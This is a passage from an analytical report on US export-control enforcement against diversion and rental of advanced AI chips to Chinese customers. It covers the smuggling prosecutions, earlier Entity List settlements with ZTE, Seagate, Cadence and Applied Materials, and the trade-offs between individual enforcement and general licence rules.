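Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The relationship gives investigators a reason to ask what he knew about Megaspeed, but does not prove he knew of any smuggling. The attorney general said the Justice Department had no evidence he had broken the law. Prosecutors have not charged him, Nvidia, Alice Huang or Megaspeed, and the criminal investigation of Megaspeed continues.

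### Rentals in Indonesia and Malaysia

INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai, gained the use of similar hardware without smuggling. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 chips in all, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for roughly $100 million. Indosat put them in a data centre in Jakarta for INF Tech to use. INF Tech said it did no research with military applications.

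The arrangement was probably lawful when the companies made it. Indonesia was not then a controlled destination for these chips, Indosat was not a Chinese company, and INF Tech rented computing power without taking possession of the racks. BIS's best argument against it would be that the servers were supplied "for" a Chinese company under the older headquarters test, because Indosat reportedly had INF Tech lined up as a customer before buying them. No public case appears to have tested that reading.

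The same deal would need a licence today. The 32 racks have an aggregate TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold in § 744.24, and Indonesia is now a controlled destination. If the rental was still running when the rule came out, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue.

Without evidence of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, the Malaysian rental by the developer with the suitcases was probably lawful under American rules too. According to Tom's Hardware, Malaysia's trade ministry looked into whether anyone had broken local law, but its inquiry did not seem to cover other countries' rules.

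In both cases, the most useful evidence came from people who knew about the deal or from documents they held. A customs record could have traced INF Tech's racks to Jakarta, and an inspection could have found them there, without revealing INF Tech's name.

### The smuggling prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to the two departments' joint statement. In these cases, prosecutors allege that hardware physically went to China or was on its way there. Peters singled out cases in Texas and Florida in his testimony. The best-known case, in New York, concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, is a defendant.

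| Case | Goods and route | Alleged or admitted concealment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, for China and Hong Kong | False descriptions of the goods and their recipients | A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged others |
| Florida | About 400 A100 chips, through Malaysia and Thailand | A company posing as a property business | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
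| New York | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, many of which went on to China | False documents, dummy servers and a pass-through buyer | One guilty plea; one plea of not guilty; two defendants not in custody |
| Taiwan | High-end AI servers, for China | Forged export documents | Prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 |

Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese defendants include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. In Taiwan, as in the United States, an indictment is an accusation and does not prove that any of them is guilty.

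The New York case began in March 2026 with charges against Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in Supermicro's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered the servers as if for itself. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million took this route over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

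Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious, put some shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that the defendants responded with thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies of the real ones. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also describes allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that false leases made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. Supermicro says the defendants deceived it, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

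BIS was to inspect Company-1's servers in December 2025. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto dummy servers. A surveillance camera recorded them. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list might have missed the swap, but asking to see the machines run a program would have exposed the dummies at once.

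Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the fourth count was obstruction of justice. Patel suggests that such a plea can produce a prosecution witness who could explain to a jury what the coded or casual messages meant.

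Sun's plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel reports that the court moved his trial to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive, and Shao, whom prosecutors added to the case in December, is believed to be in China. An American jury may never hear the evidence against either man unless he enters a country willing to extradite him.

### Evidence of knowledge in smuggling and in open rentals

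The alleged use of thousands of dummy servers for concealment is strong evidence of knowledge because it is hard to explain any other way. If prosecutors prove that a defendant helped to stage them, a jury could infer that the defendant knew the real servers were gone and expected the authorities to object. This would support a finding of wilfulness as well as knowledge of the facts.

Other allegations are less conclusive on their own. According to Gulf News, prosecutors say that Liaw urged compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review", but honest sales managers do that too. Prosecutors also quote a July 2025 message in which he asked Shao to order 256 servers quickly. The message shows that Liaw wanted Shao's business, but prosecutors need other evidence that he knew the servers would go to China without a licence. They allege that the defendants discussed delivery locations in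 China on encrypted apps, and those messages would be much stronger evidence that he knew.

In an openly contracted rental, most of this evidence would not exist:

| Alleged act in the New York case | What it suggests | Counterpart in an open rental |
|---|---|---|
| Naming Company-1 as the end user in false documents | The parties expected the real buyer to be a problem | None, because the contract names the Chinese customer |
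| Staging dummy servers and moving serial numbers | The people involved knew that the real servers were gone | None, because the real servers are in place |
| Repacking servers in unmarked boxes | Someone wanted to hide the contents on the way to China | None, because the servers stay in the data centre |
| Using a pass-through buyer | The real customer wanted to stay hidden | None, unless a shell company signs the rental in the customer's place |
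| Discussing destinations in China | The parties knew where the servers were going | Emails about setting up accounts for users in China |

In an open rental, the data centre's operator knows who its customer is because the contract states the customer's name and the number of chips. Under § 744.24, these facts could be enough for a civil case if the operator has no licence. Wilfulness is harder to prove, because renting openly is some evidence that the operator believed its business was lawful.

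A hidden rental falls between the two. The developer with the suitcases set up a company in Kuala Lumpur that resembles the pass-through buyer in New York, but the servers were real and stayed in Malaysia, and there was probably no licence requirement to evade. If a Chinese customer and a data centre used the same arrangement today for 300 servers, a message about avoiding scrutiny could help prove that they knew about § 744.24 and meant to get around it.

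## Learning from earlier Entity List cases

Most defendants in the chip-smuggling prosecutions have not faced a jury, so much of the case against them is still allegation. Four older cases are finished, and in each the company admitted what BIS accused it of. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone networks, sent American goods to Iran through shell companies. Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials supplied Chinese customers that were on the Entity List. These cases show how BIS proves who a customer was and what a supplier's staff knew, although none of them concerned rented computing power.

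### How BIS lists a company

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members are the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury (BIS, 2023). A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This test, which appears in BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, is much easier to meet than the standard for a violation. The company need not have broken any American law, and it gets no hearing beforehand, although it can ask the committee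 to remove it later. When BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in May 2019, it cited an indictment that had not yet gone to trial. When it listed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, in December 2020, it cited China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the Chinese military industry.

Once a company is on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it any item that its entry covers. For Huawei and SMIC, that means everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that are not on BIS's list of sensitive products. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, the end user or a consignee. A supplier can owe a civil penalty even if it never checked the list.

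Listing does not freeze a company's money or stop Americans from buying its products. It also controls items but not services, which is an important limit because cloud computing is a service.

### ZTE's written plans and false promises

BIS added ZTE to the Entity List in March 2016. According to the Commerce Department (2017), it relied mainly on two internal ZTE documents. One indicated that the company had sent controlled goods to sanctioned countries in breach of American law, and the other explained how to use "detached" shell companies to supply Iran. The listing threatened ZTE's supply of American components, although BIS soon postponed most of its effect with a temporary licence. The Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* reports that the threat to its supply brought ZTE to negotiate.

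According to the Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, ZTE finalised contracts in December 2010 to build telephone networks in Iran. It planned for Beijing 8 Star, a company it funded and controlled, to buy the American parts so that ZTE would seem uninvolved. Beijing 8 Star had never bought or shipped anything. In the end, ZTE bought and shipped the parts itself, packed them among its own products and left them off the customs forms. In September 2011, four senior managers signed a memo that proposed more of these "isolation companies". ZTE paused its shipments after Reuters reported on them in 2012, but resumed them while American investigators were examining the earlier ones. Between 2010 and 2016, it sent Iran about $32 million of American goods.

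ZTE also hid the renewed trade from its own lawyers. About 13 employees removed the records from its databases before outside accountants could see them, and the company set those employees' email accounts to delete messages every night. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* adds that each of the employees signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of one million yuan, or about $150,000. Together with the 2011 memo, this concealment is about as strong as evidence of wilfulness gets, because the managers wrote down both the legal risk and their plan to avoid it.

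In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay $892 million to three agencies. It admitted 380 violations of the EAR, 96 of them for obstructing the investigation. BIS's penalty was $661 million, of which it suspended $300 million on condition that ZTE comply with the settlement.

ZTE had also told BIS that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees. When BIS asked for proof in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk the whole company over some letters and bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE's reasons could not make the statements true, and in April it barred ZTE from American exports for seven years. It lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order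 Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) puts the total civil penalty at $1.761 billion, including the $361 million ZTE paid in 2017.

Beijing 8 Star resembles the resellers that now approach data centres. A provider should ask who is behind a new company that is funded by another firm and has no trading history. The second half of the case is a warning for anyone who obtains a licence under § 744.24 by promising to keep certain users out. BIS may check, and a false assurance can bring a heavier penalty than the original violation.

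The case also shows the value of leverage. ZTE had a strong reason to settle because its products depended on American parts, and much of the best evidence was in its own files. A Chinese developer that only rents chips has less to lose from a ban on exports to it, and its records may never leave China.

### How the controls on Huawei grew, and Seagate's mistake

BIS had listed more than 100 Huawei companies by August 2019 and more than 150 by the end of 2020. The listings had limited effect at first. Four days after the first one, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers continue to support existing Huawei networks and phones. It renewed the licence several times before letting it lapse in August 2020. Foreign factories could also keep supplying Huawei with products that fell outside the EAR, including many chips made with American equipment.

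In May 2020, BIS extended the EAR to chips that foreign factories made with certain American technology to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed. BIS closed that route on 17 August 2020, after public commenters had pointed out ways around the May rule. From then on, a foreign-made product needed a licence if the supplier knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction and the product came from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that was itself the direct product of specified American technology or software.

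Lawyers call this a foreign direct product rule. BIS has since written similar rules for other listed companies and marks their entries with footnotes. One of them, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covers certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment for companies with a "Footnote 5" designation. Two companies on the same list can therefore face different restrictions, so a supplier has to read the whole entry, not just the name.

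Seagate was one of the world's three makers of hard disk drives. The other two stopped selling to Huawei after the August 2020 rule, but Seagate's finance chief said publicly that he saw no "particular restriction" on its sales. BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* explains that Seagate wrongly considered only the last stage of its manufacturing when applying the rule. BIS counted equipment used at any stage, such as a laser system that checked the disks for defects. By September 2021, Seagate had supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million for 429 violations.

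BIS easily proved the knowledge that the Huawei rule required, because Seagate had signed a strategic agreement with Huawei. BIS did not have to prove that Seagate understood the rule, but the order still records several warnings to Seagate. In January 2021, one of Seagate's equipment suppliers warned that drives made with the supplier's machines could need a licence, and Seagate kept shipping for another eight months.

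A cloud provider runs the same risk if it misreads § 744.24, for example by treating linked data centres as separate. Seagate's rivals gave it a useful clue by stopping their sales. Competitors are sometimes more cautious than the law requires, so their refusal to serve a customer does not by itself prove that serving it would be illegal, but a provider should find out why they refused before it accepts the customer.

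### Cadence and the university with another name

Cadence Design Systems, the chip-design company, settled in July 2025 over what it had "reason to know". Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which answers to China's top military body. BIS added the university to the Entity List on 18 February 2015 because the university had used American processors in supercomputers that BIS believed were used for nuclear explosive work.

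Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias of the university. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans of hardware, software and chip designs to CSCC, worth $45.3 million in total, the last in September 2020. BIS did not add the name CSCC to the university's entry until June 2022, so a search of the list at the time of the sales would not have found it. This did not excuse Cadence, because an alias is still the listed party and Cadence's staff had reason to know who was using this one.

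The evidence came from almost every part of Cadence's business. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The customer's address in the company's database, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but there was a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus. Sales staff sent letters to people "from CSCC" at the university, inviting them to training courses. Engineers installed equipment on the campus, which one technician described as "military based".

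Finance staff in other countries had different clues. A credit manager found almost nothing about CSCC in English or Chinese, and the usual business directories did not list it. A vice president suggested relying on its payment record, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products. In January 2019, Cadence had also asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Such a letter would have proved little, because CSCC had a strong reason to lie and Cadence's own engineers could see where the equipment went.

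Some of Cadence's sales staff knew enough on their own, so BIS did not need to combine what different employees knew. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that employees in China hid the connection to the university from the company's compliance staff. On the day the university was listed, Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to it would need a licence. The company was still responsible for what its sales staff did after reading that message.

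Cadence's American lawyers discovered the link in September 2020, and the company stopped supplying CSCC. It then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared personnel with CSCC. One employee called them "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer of the software and designs under General Prohibition Ten because the original exports had been illegal. A cloud provider that discovers a customer is prohibited should be wary of moving that customer's work to an affiliate's account.

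Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million, and the criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million. BIS and the Justice Department each gave credit for payments to the other, so the company paid a little over $140 million in total. The Justice Department counted at least 59 exports, but BIS counted them differently.

Three of BIS's 61 charges come closest to cloud computing. Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron downloaded Cadence software after BIS had listed them, because Cadence's systems did not fully block them. They could not run most of it without licence keys, which Cadence withheld. BIS still counted the downloads as exports, and it did not have to prove that anyone at Cadence knew about them. If the same companies had run the programs on a Cadence server instead of downloading them, there would probably have been no export under the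 cloud opinions.

BIS has since changed its position slightly. Under its December 2024 rule, a software key needs the same licence as the software it unlocks, and a key for hardware falls under the matching software category. BIS was describing software licence keys, so the rule is a weak basis for arguing that a password for a remote server is also a key to hardware. If ordinary logins had counted, BIS would have had less need for § 744.24.

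### Applied Materials and the South Korean route

The American company Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence to supply some of its equipment to SMIC. The next day, a manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea".

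The company had been planning since the spring to start building SMIC's implanters in Massachusetts and finish them at its South Korean subsidiary. Its trade staff believed that enough work in South Korea would "substantially transform" the machines into foreign products outside the EAR. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. BIS concluded that the machines were still American and only passing through South Korea on their way to SMIC, because production began in the United States after SMIC had placed an order, and nearly all the parts came from there.

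Applied Materials' computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block when an order passed their checklist for substantial transformation. The company made 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more. BIS charged one attempt, in November 2020, as a breach of the is-informed letter because SMIC was not yet on the Entity List.

The 56 violations involved equipment worth $126,250,150, and the penalty in February 2026 was $252,500,300, twice that value. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that this was the statutory maximum. BIS (2026) called it its second-highest penalty ever, which is correct only if ZTE is left out. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department closed its own investigation without taking action.

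The evidence of what the company believed is mixed. Internal messages show that it feared losing SMIC to foreign competitors and expected the loss of implanter sales alone to cost $112 million to $150 million a year, which gave it a strong motive to find a way around the letter. But it was applying to BIS for licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly, and BIS described the South Korean plan as the result of a misunderstanding.

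A cloud company could make a similar mistake by moving a blocked customer's contract from its American parent to a foreign subsidiary. The move may help under § 744.6, which does not cover separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, but it would not help under § 744.24, which applies to the chips wherever they are. A company that plans to rely on such a distinction can ask BIS for an advisory opinion first.

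### Concealment and punishment

| Company | Violations admitted to BIS | Value of the goods | BIS penalty | Criminal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | 380 | About $32 million of American goods sent to Iran | $661 million, raised to $1.761 billion in 2018 | Guilty plea |
| Seagate | 429 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | None announced |
| Cadence | 61 | $45.3 million sold or lent to the university | $95.3 million | Guilty plea |
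| Applied Materials | 56 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | Investigation closed without action |

Employees at the two companies that pleaded guilty hid the real customer, while the other two companies dealt openly with Huawei or SMIC because they misread the rules. This difference fits the requirement that a violation be wilful to be criminal, although four cases are a small sample and prosecutors rarely explain why they did not bring charges.

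A company could face a large civil penalty even for an honest mistake. Seagate paid about 27% of the value of its sales, and by BIS's estimate the penalty was more than twice its profit on them. Applied Materials paid 200% of the value of its sales. The is-informed letter may account for some of the difference, since BIS had warned Applied Materials about SMIC by name.

All four companies settled, so no judge ruled on BIS's reading of the rules. A cloud provider with a good legal argument might do better in court than these cases suggest, but it would risk a larger penalty and having its internal emails made public.

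### Why listed companies could still rent chips

In March 2023, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. BIS had listed iFlytek in October 2019, along with other companies that it linked to surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. The newspaper also reported that SenseTime, a facial-recognition company listed at the same time, had used intermediaries to buy restricted American components.

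The two reports describe different legal situations. If an intermediary buys a chip and delivers it to SenseTime, a listed company receives an item, so the delivery needs a licence. If a cloud company keeps the chip and sells iFlytek computing time, the sale is a service under BIS's opinions. The provider could therefore know that its customer was on the Entity List and still not need a licence, unless another rule applied. For example, a US person would have needed one if it knew that the work would assist a weapons programme.

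A denial order might have covered more than an Entity List listing, which does not stop a company from renting computing power. The standard terms, which BIS included in the Applied Materials settlement but suspended, forbid a denied company to use items "exported or to be exported from the United States" or benefit from any transaction involving them. A remote customer arguably does both. But many Nvidia servers are not exported from the United States, because they travel directly from factories in Asia to data centres elsewhere in the region. BIS also generally needs a violation, or evidence that one is imminent, before it can issue a denial order, whereas it can list a company on much weaker grounds.

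The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. But the rule uses the headquarters test, so it does not depend on whether a company is on the Entity List. If iFlytek rented 2,000 H100s in Japan to train a language model today, the data centre would need a licence because iFlytek is Chinese. § 744.24 would not apply if iFlytek rented 700, even though it is on the list. A listed company based in Singapore with no Chinese parent could rent any number without triggering § 744.24.

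### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

A listing covers the named company and its aliases, but not subsidiaries that are separate legal entities, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary to buy for it. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to prevent this by covering foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that BIS modelled the rule on a long-standing Treasury rule for economic sanctions. The Affiliates Rule also applies to companies owned by parties on BIS's separate list of military end users.

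Kharon shows how the calculation works when ownership runs through a chain of companies. Suppose two listed companies own 35% and 15% of company C. Together they own half, so C is restricted. If C owns half of company D, D is restricted too, although the listed companies' combined indirect share of D is only 25%. But if a single listed company owns 49% of C and C owns all of D, neither C nor D is restricted. An owner close to the limit can therefore avoid the rule by selling a small stake, though BIS treats a large minority stake as a red flag.

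The rule is based on ownership, not control, and listing a subsidiary does not extend the restrictions to its parent. The rule also exempts companies in the United States, so it would not have stopped Aivres, the Californian branch of Inspur, from buying Nvidia servers in the United States.

BIS suspended the rule because of a trade deal and has not said that the rule was badly designed. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* links the suspension to talks between President Trump and President Xi in South Korea, after which China suspended its new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. The suspension still applies to affiliates in every country. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September and cited efforts to reach a broader deal with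 China.

The rule was therefore not in force in early December 2026, and it will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. A supplier that signs a contract in December for delivery in February should check the buyer's owners now. Even during the suspension, a sale to a subsidiary acting as a front for its listed parent is probably unlawful.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes less difference for advanced chips, because a Singapore subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent already fails the headquarters test, whether or not the parent is on the list. The rule matters more for other data-centre equipment, such as storage and ordinary servers, and for joint ventures in which a listed company owns half but the ultimate parent is Korean or Japanese. The rule would not restrict remote access by itself, because it extends the Entity List's controls on items to more companies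 but not to services.

Nor would it have been needed in the Cadence case. CSCC was the university under another name, so the existing listing already covered it.

### Applying the cases to a cloud rental

If an American cloud provider with a data centre in Japan rented 600 H100s to CSCC, and its staff knew as much about the customer as Cadence's did, most of the evidence of the customer's identity would be the same. There would be emails to university addresses, training invitations and a credit check that found nothing. The provider might have better records, because it creates an account for each user. No technician would visit the campus, but login records could show connections from Changsha unless the users routed their traffic through another country.

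BIS could therefore prove that the provider knew its customer was a listed military university, but it would still have trouble finding a violation. The provider delivered no item, so the Entity List's licence requirement does not apply. The rental is below the threshold in § 744.24, and a military university is not necessarily an intelligence organisation.

The best remaining charge would be under § 744.6, and BIS's published reason for listing the university may help support it. A provider that has read that reason knows BIS suspected the university of nuclear explosive work, and has good grounds to ask what the model is for. But the suspicion, published in 2015, was about particular supercomputers and does not prove the purpose of a model trained many years later. The published reasons for listing Huawei and iFlytek would help even less, since they concerned Iran and Xinjiang.

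If CSCC instead rented 1,000 chips to train a language model, BIS would have a much stronger case. The provider would need a licence under § 744.24 because the customer is based in China. The evidence of the alias would help prove the violation itself, and neither the listing nor the model's purpose would matter.

The Applied Materials case is harder to apply to cloud computing. BIS relied on the fact that SMIC had ordered the machines before production began and was always going to be their user. INF Tech's arrangement in Jakarta was similar in that the operator reportedly had its customer lined up before it bought the racks. But an ion implanter in a Chinese factory is likely to serve the same company for years. The Jakarta operator can lease the racks to another customer, such as a bank, when the current lease ends, and a shared cloud can change users within an hour. Investigators therefore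 have to establish who was using the chips, and what the provider knew, for each period of the rental.

Physical deliveries also made the penalties easier to calculate. In the Applied Materials case, BIS could count each shipment and use the price of the equipment. For a rental that breaches § 744.24, the transaction value could be either the rent or the value of the chips. The rent for the 1,000 H100s in the Osaka example was about $5.8 million, which would allow a penalty of up to about $12 million. The 125 servers holding those chips would be worth about $31 million at $250,000 each, which would raise the maximum penalty to more than $62 million. BIS has not yet brought a public case that shows which figure it would use.

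## Choosing between action against one company and a general restriction

Cadence made its last sale to the listed university in September 2020 and settled in July 2025, almost five years later. Applied Materials settled more than three and a half years after its last shipment to SMIC. DeepSeek, by comparison, trained V3 in about two months. If BIS relied on cases like these to control AI training, it would usually finish them long after the developer had finished the model, and the developer would still have the model after any fine. BIS can act sooner on weaker evidence, or restrict a whole class of customers without evidence against any one of them, but both choices put more lawful business at risk.

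### From a warning letter to a rule for a whole country

The main measures, from narrow to broad, are these:

| Measure | Proof needed | Speed | Whom it affects | If BIS is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Signs of a possible violation | Days or weeks | The recipient | The company pays nothing but has a warning on file |
| Is-informed letter | An unacceptable risk of a prohibited use | Can apply the same day | The recipient and its customers | Lawful sales stop until BIS grants a licence or withdraws the letter |
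| Settlement | Enough to convince the company that it might lose | Usually years | The company | The company has paid to avoid a longer fight |
| Prosecution | Guilt, including wilfulness, beyond reasonable doubt | Usually years | The defendants | A jury can acquit, but only after a costly trial |
| Denial order | A violation or, for a temporary order, evidence that one is imminent | Days for a temporary order, often years otherwise | The company and everyone who supplies it | The company loses American goods while it appeals |
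| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that the company is a risk | Weeks or months | The company and its suppliers worldwide | The company needs a unanimous vote to get off the list |
| Licence requirement for a class of customers | A general finding about the class | Months or years to write, then immediate | Every customer in the class and its suppliers | Lawful business everywhere needs permission |
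| Licence requirement for a country | A general finding about the country | The same | Nearly every buyer in the country | Lawful buyers pay for it, and relations with their government suffer |

A letter is the least severe measure, but it can be the most useful if BIS learns of a rental in time. Suppose BIS discovers that the Singapore reseller in Osaka is acting for a Beijing developer. A letter the next day that names the developer and explains how BIS knows would give the data centre the knowledge it lacked. The data centre would then need a licence under § 744.24 before starting the service. No prosecutor could have stopped the rental that quickly. But BIS never learns of most secret rentals, and a letter does nothing about those.

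An is-informed letter is almost as fast. BIS can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. But a mistake can be very expensive, because the letter may cover a company's main product. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, the government changed its mind and promised to grant licences.

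BIS can also use these letters as a first step towards a general rule. Its letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022 came about six weeks before the first chip rules applied similar limits to every supplier. During those weeks, a competitor without a letter could in principle have sold a chip that Nvidia and AMD could not.

A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. BIS can issue one without hearing the company first, but must show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation. Adding a company to the Entity List requires less, and the committee that decides can rely on intelligence it never shows the company. Neither measure was designed for cloud computing. A listed company can still rent chips, and it is arguable whether even a denial order covers the use of servers that never passed through the United States.

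Prosecution gives the accused the most protection. It also gives BIS the least control, because the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges and may ask BIS to pause its own inquiry, as it did with Megaspeed. A trial can also force the government to choose between revealing an intelligence source and dropping a charge. But only prosecution can lead to prison, which may deter a manager who regards fines as a business expense.

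### Judging a licence application is not the same as investigating a company

Section 744.24 is a general restriction because BIS requires a licence from every supplier of a large Chinese customer, even though it reviews each application separately. BIS accuses no one of wrongdoing when it requires these licences. In individual enforcement, by contrast, BIS starts with a suspicion about one company and has to prove that the company broke a rule.

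A general restriction moves the burden of producing evidence from BIS to the licence applicant. If a Japanese data centre wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese carmaker for a driver-assistance model, it has to explain who the carmaker is and what it will do with the chips. BIS can refuse the licence if the answers are too vague. In an enforcement case, vague answers might be suspicious, but they would not prove a violation.

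BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, such as a requirement to provide hourly usage records for each chip or a ban on giving the model to the armed forces. The records requirement lets BIS obtain a foreign operator's records without the help of a foreign court. If the operator breaks the conditions, that violation is much easier to prove than a secret military purpose.

Applicants have little protection against a bad decision. A company that is refused a licence by BIS can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress exempted these decisions from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies. Delay can do as much harm as refusal. The EAR give BIS and the other reviewing departments 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. A data centre with existing Chinese customers that applied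 for a licence on 1 December 2026 might wait until 1 March 2027, almost two weeks after its deadline for obtaining one.

The standard for reviewing licence applications matters as much as the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, a licence requirement is close to a ban, and few companies apply. BIS gave this reason for expecting 100 more applications a year after it relaxed the standard for some chips in January 2026.

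### What favours a general restriction

The case for restricting everyone is strongest when a mistake cannot be undone. BIS can sometimes recover a smuggled server, or at least stop its manufacturer from repairing it. But the engineers with the suitcases took their model home on hard drives, and no American agency could reach it there. A licence requirement applies before training begins, so it can prevent that loss if the parties obey it.

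Difficulty of proof also favors a general restriction. A customer's headquarters and number of chips are far easier to establish than the purpose of its model, and BIS has only 299 enforcement positions to cover all controlled products. A rule based on headquarters and quantity lets each investigator handle more cases. Honest companies can also apply it themselves, at no cost to BIS.

The main argument against a general restriction is that it mostly burdens lawful customers if most of the companies in the class plan nothing harmful. BIS can reduce this problem by defining the class more narrowly, with a size threshold, such as the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, or an exception for harmless work, such as the one for recommender systems. But dishonest customers can pretend to qualify for each exception.

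Customers can weaken either approach by switching to a substitute. After BIS acts against one provider, the customer can move to another. A general restriction covers both providers, but the customer may then buy Chinese chips, split its order into rentals below the threshold or go to a smuggler. BIS therefore needs to ask how much worse the customer's next-best option is, since a restriction achieves little if that option is nearly as good.

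General rules usually give fairer notice. Everyone can read a published rule before signing a contract, whereas a company may learn from the Federal Register that BIS has listed it. That advantage disappears if a rule takes effect immediately or if BIS uses it to reinterpret old contracts. Individual enforcement is fairer in another respect, because BIS has to look at what the company did.

Either choice can cause difficulties with foreign governments. BIS needed Singapore's police for its inspection of Megaspeed, and it would need Malaysia's help to question a local operator. A general rule requires less help from foreign governments, because companies submit their records to BIS with their applications. But a government that cooperates in a case against one suspected smuggler may resent a rule that treats its whole country as a smuggling risk.

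### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 400 customers in a region rent enough advanced chips to matter, and 20 of them secretly work for prohibited users. BIS can require a licence for every rental, or it can investigate the 30 customers that look most suspicious.

Each licence application costs $150,000, including the applicant's legal fees, officials' time and the cost of delay. Each investigation costs $1 million. With a licence requirement, BIS still has to investigate ten companies that appear to have avoided it. Licensing stops 15 of the 20 prohibited customers, while investigating suspects stops only eight. Each prohibited customer that BIS misses causes $10 million of harm.

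| | Screening all 400 customers | Investigating 30 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | $60 million | None |
| Investigations | $10 million | $30 million |
| Harm from customers that BIS misses | $50 million (5 customers) | $120 million (12 customers) |
| Total | $120 million | $150 million |

Screening every customer requires $40 million more in direct spending than investigating suspects, but it stops seven more prohibited customers. It costs less overall if each of those seven would have caused more than about $5.7 million of harm. If the harm is smaller, BIS should investigate only suspects.

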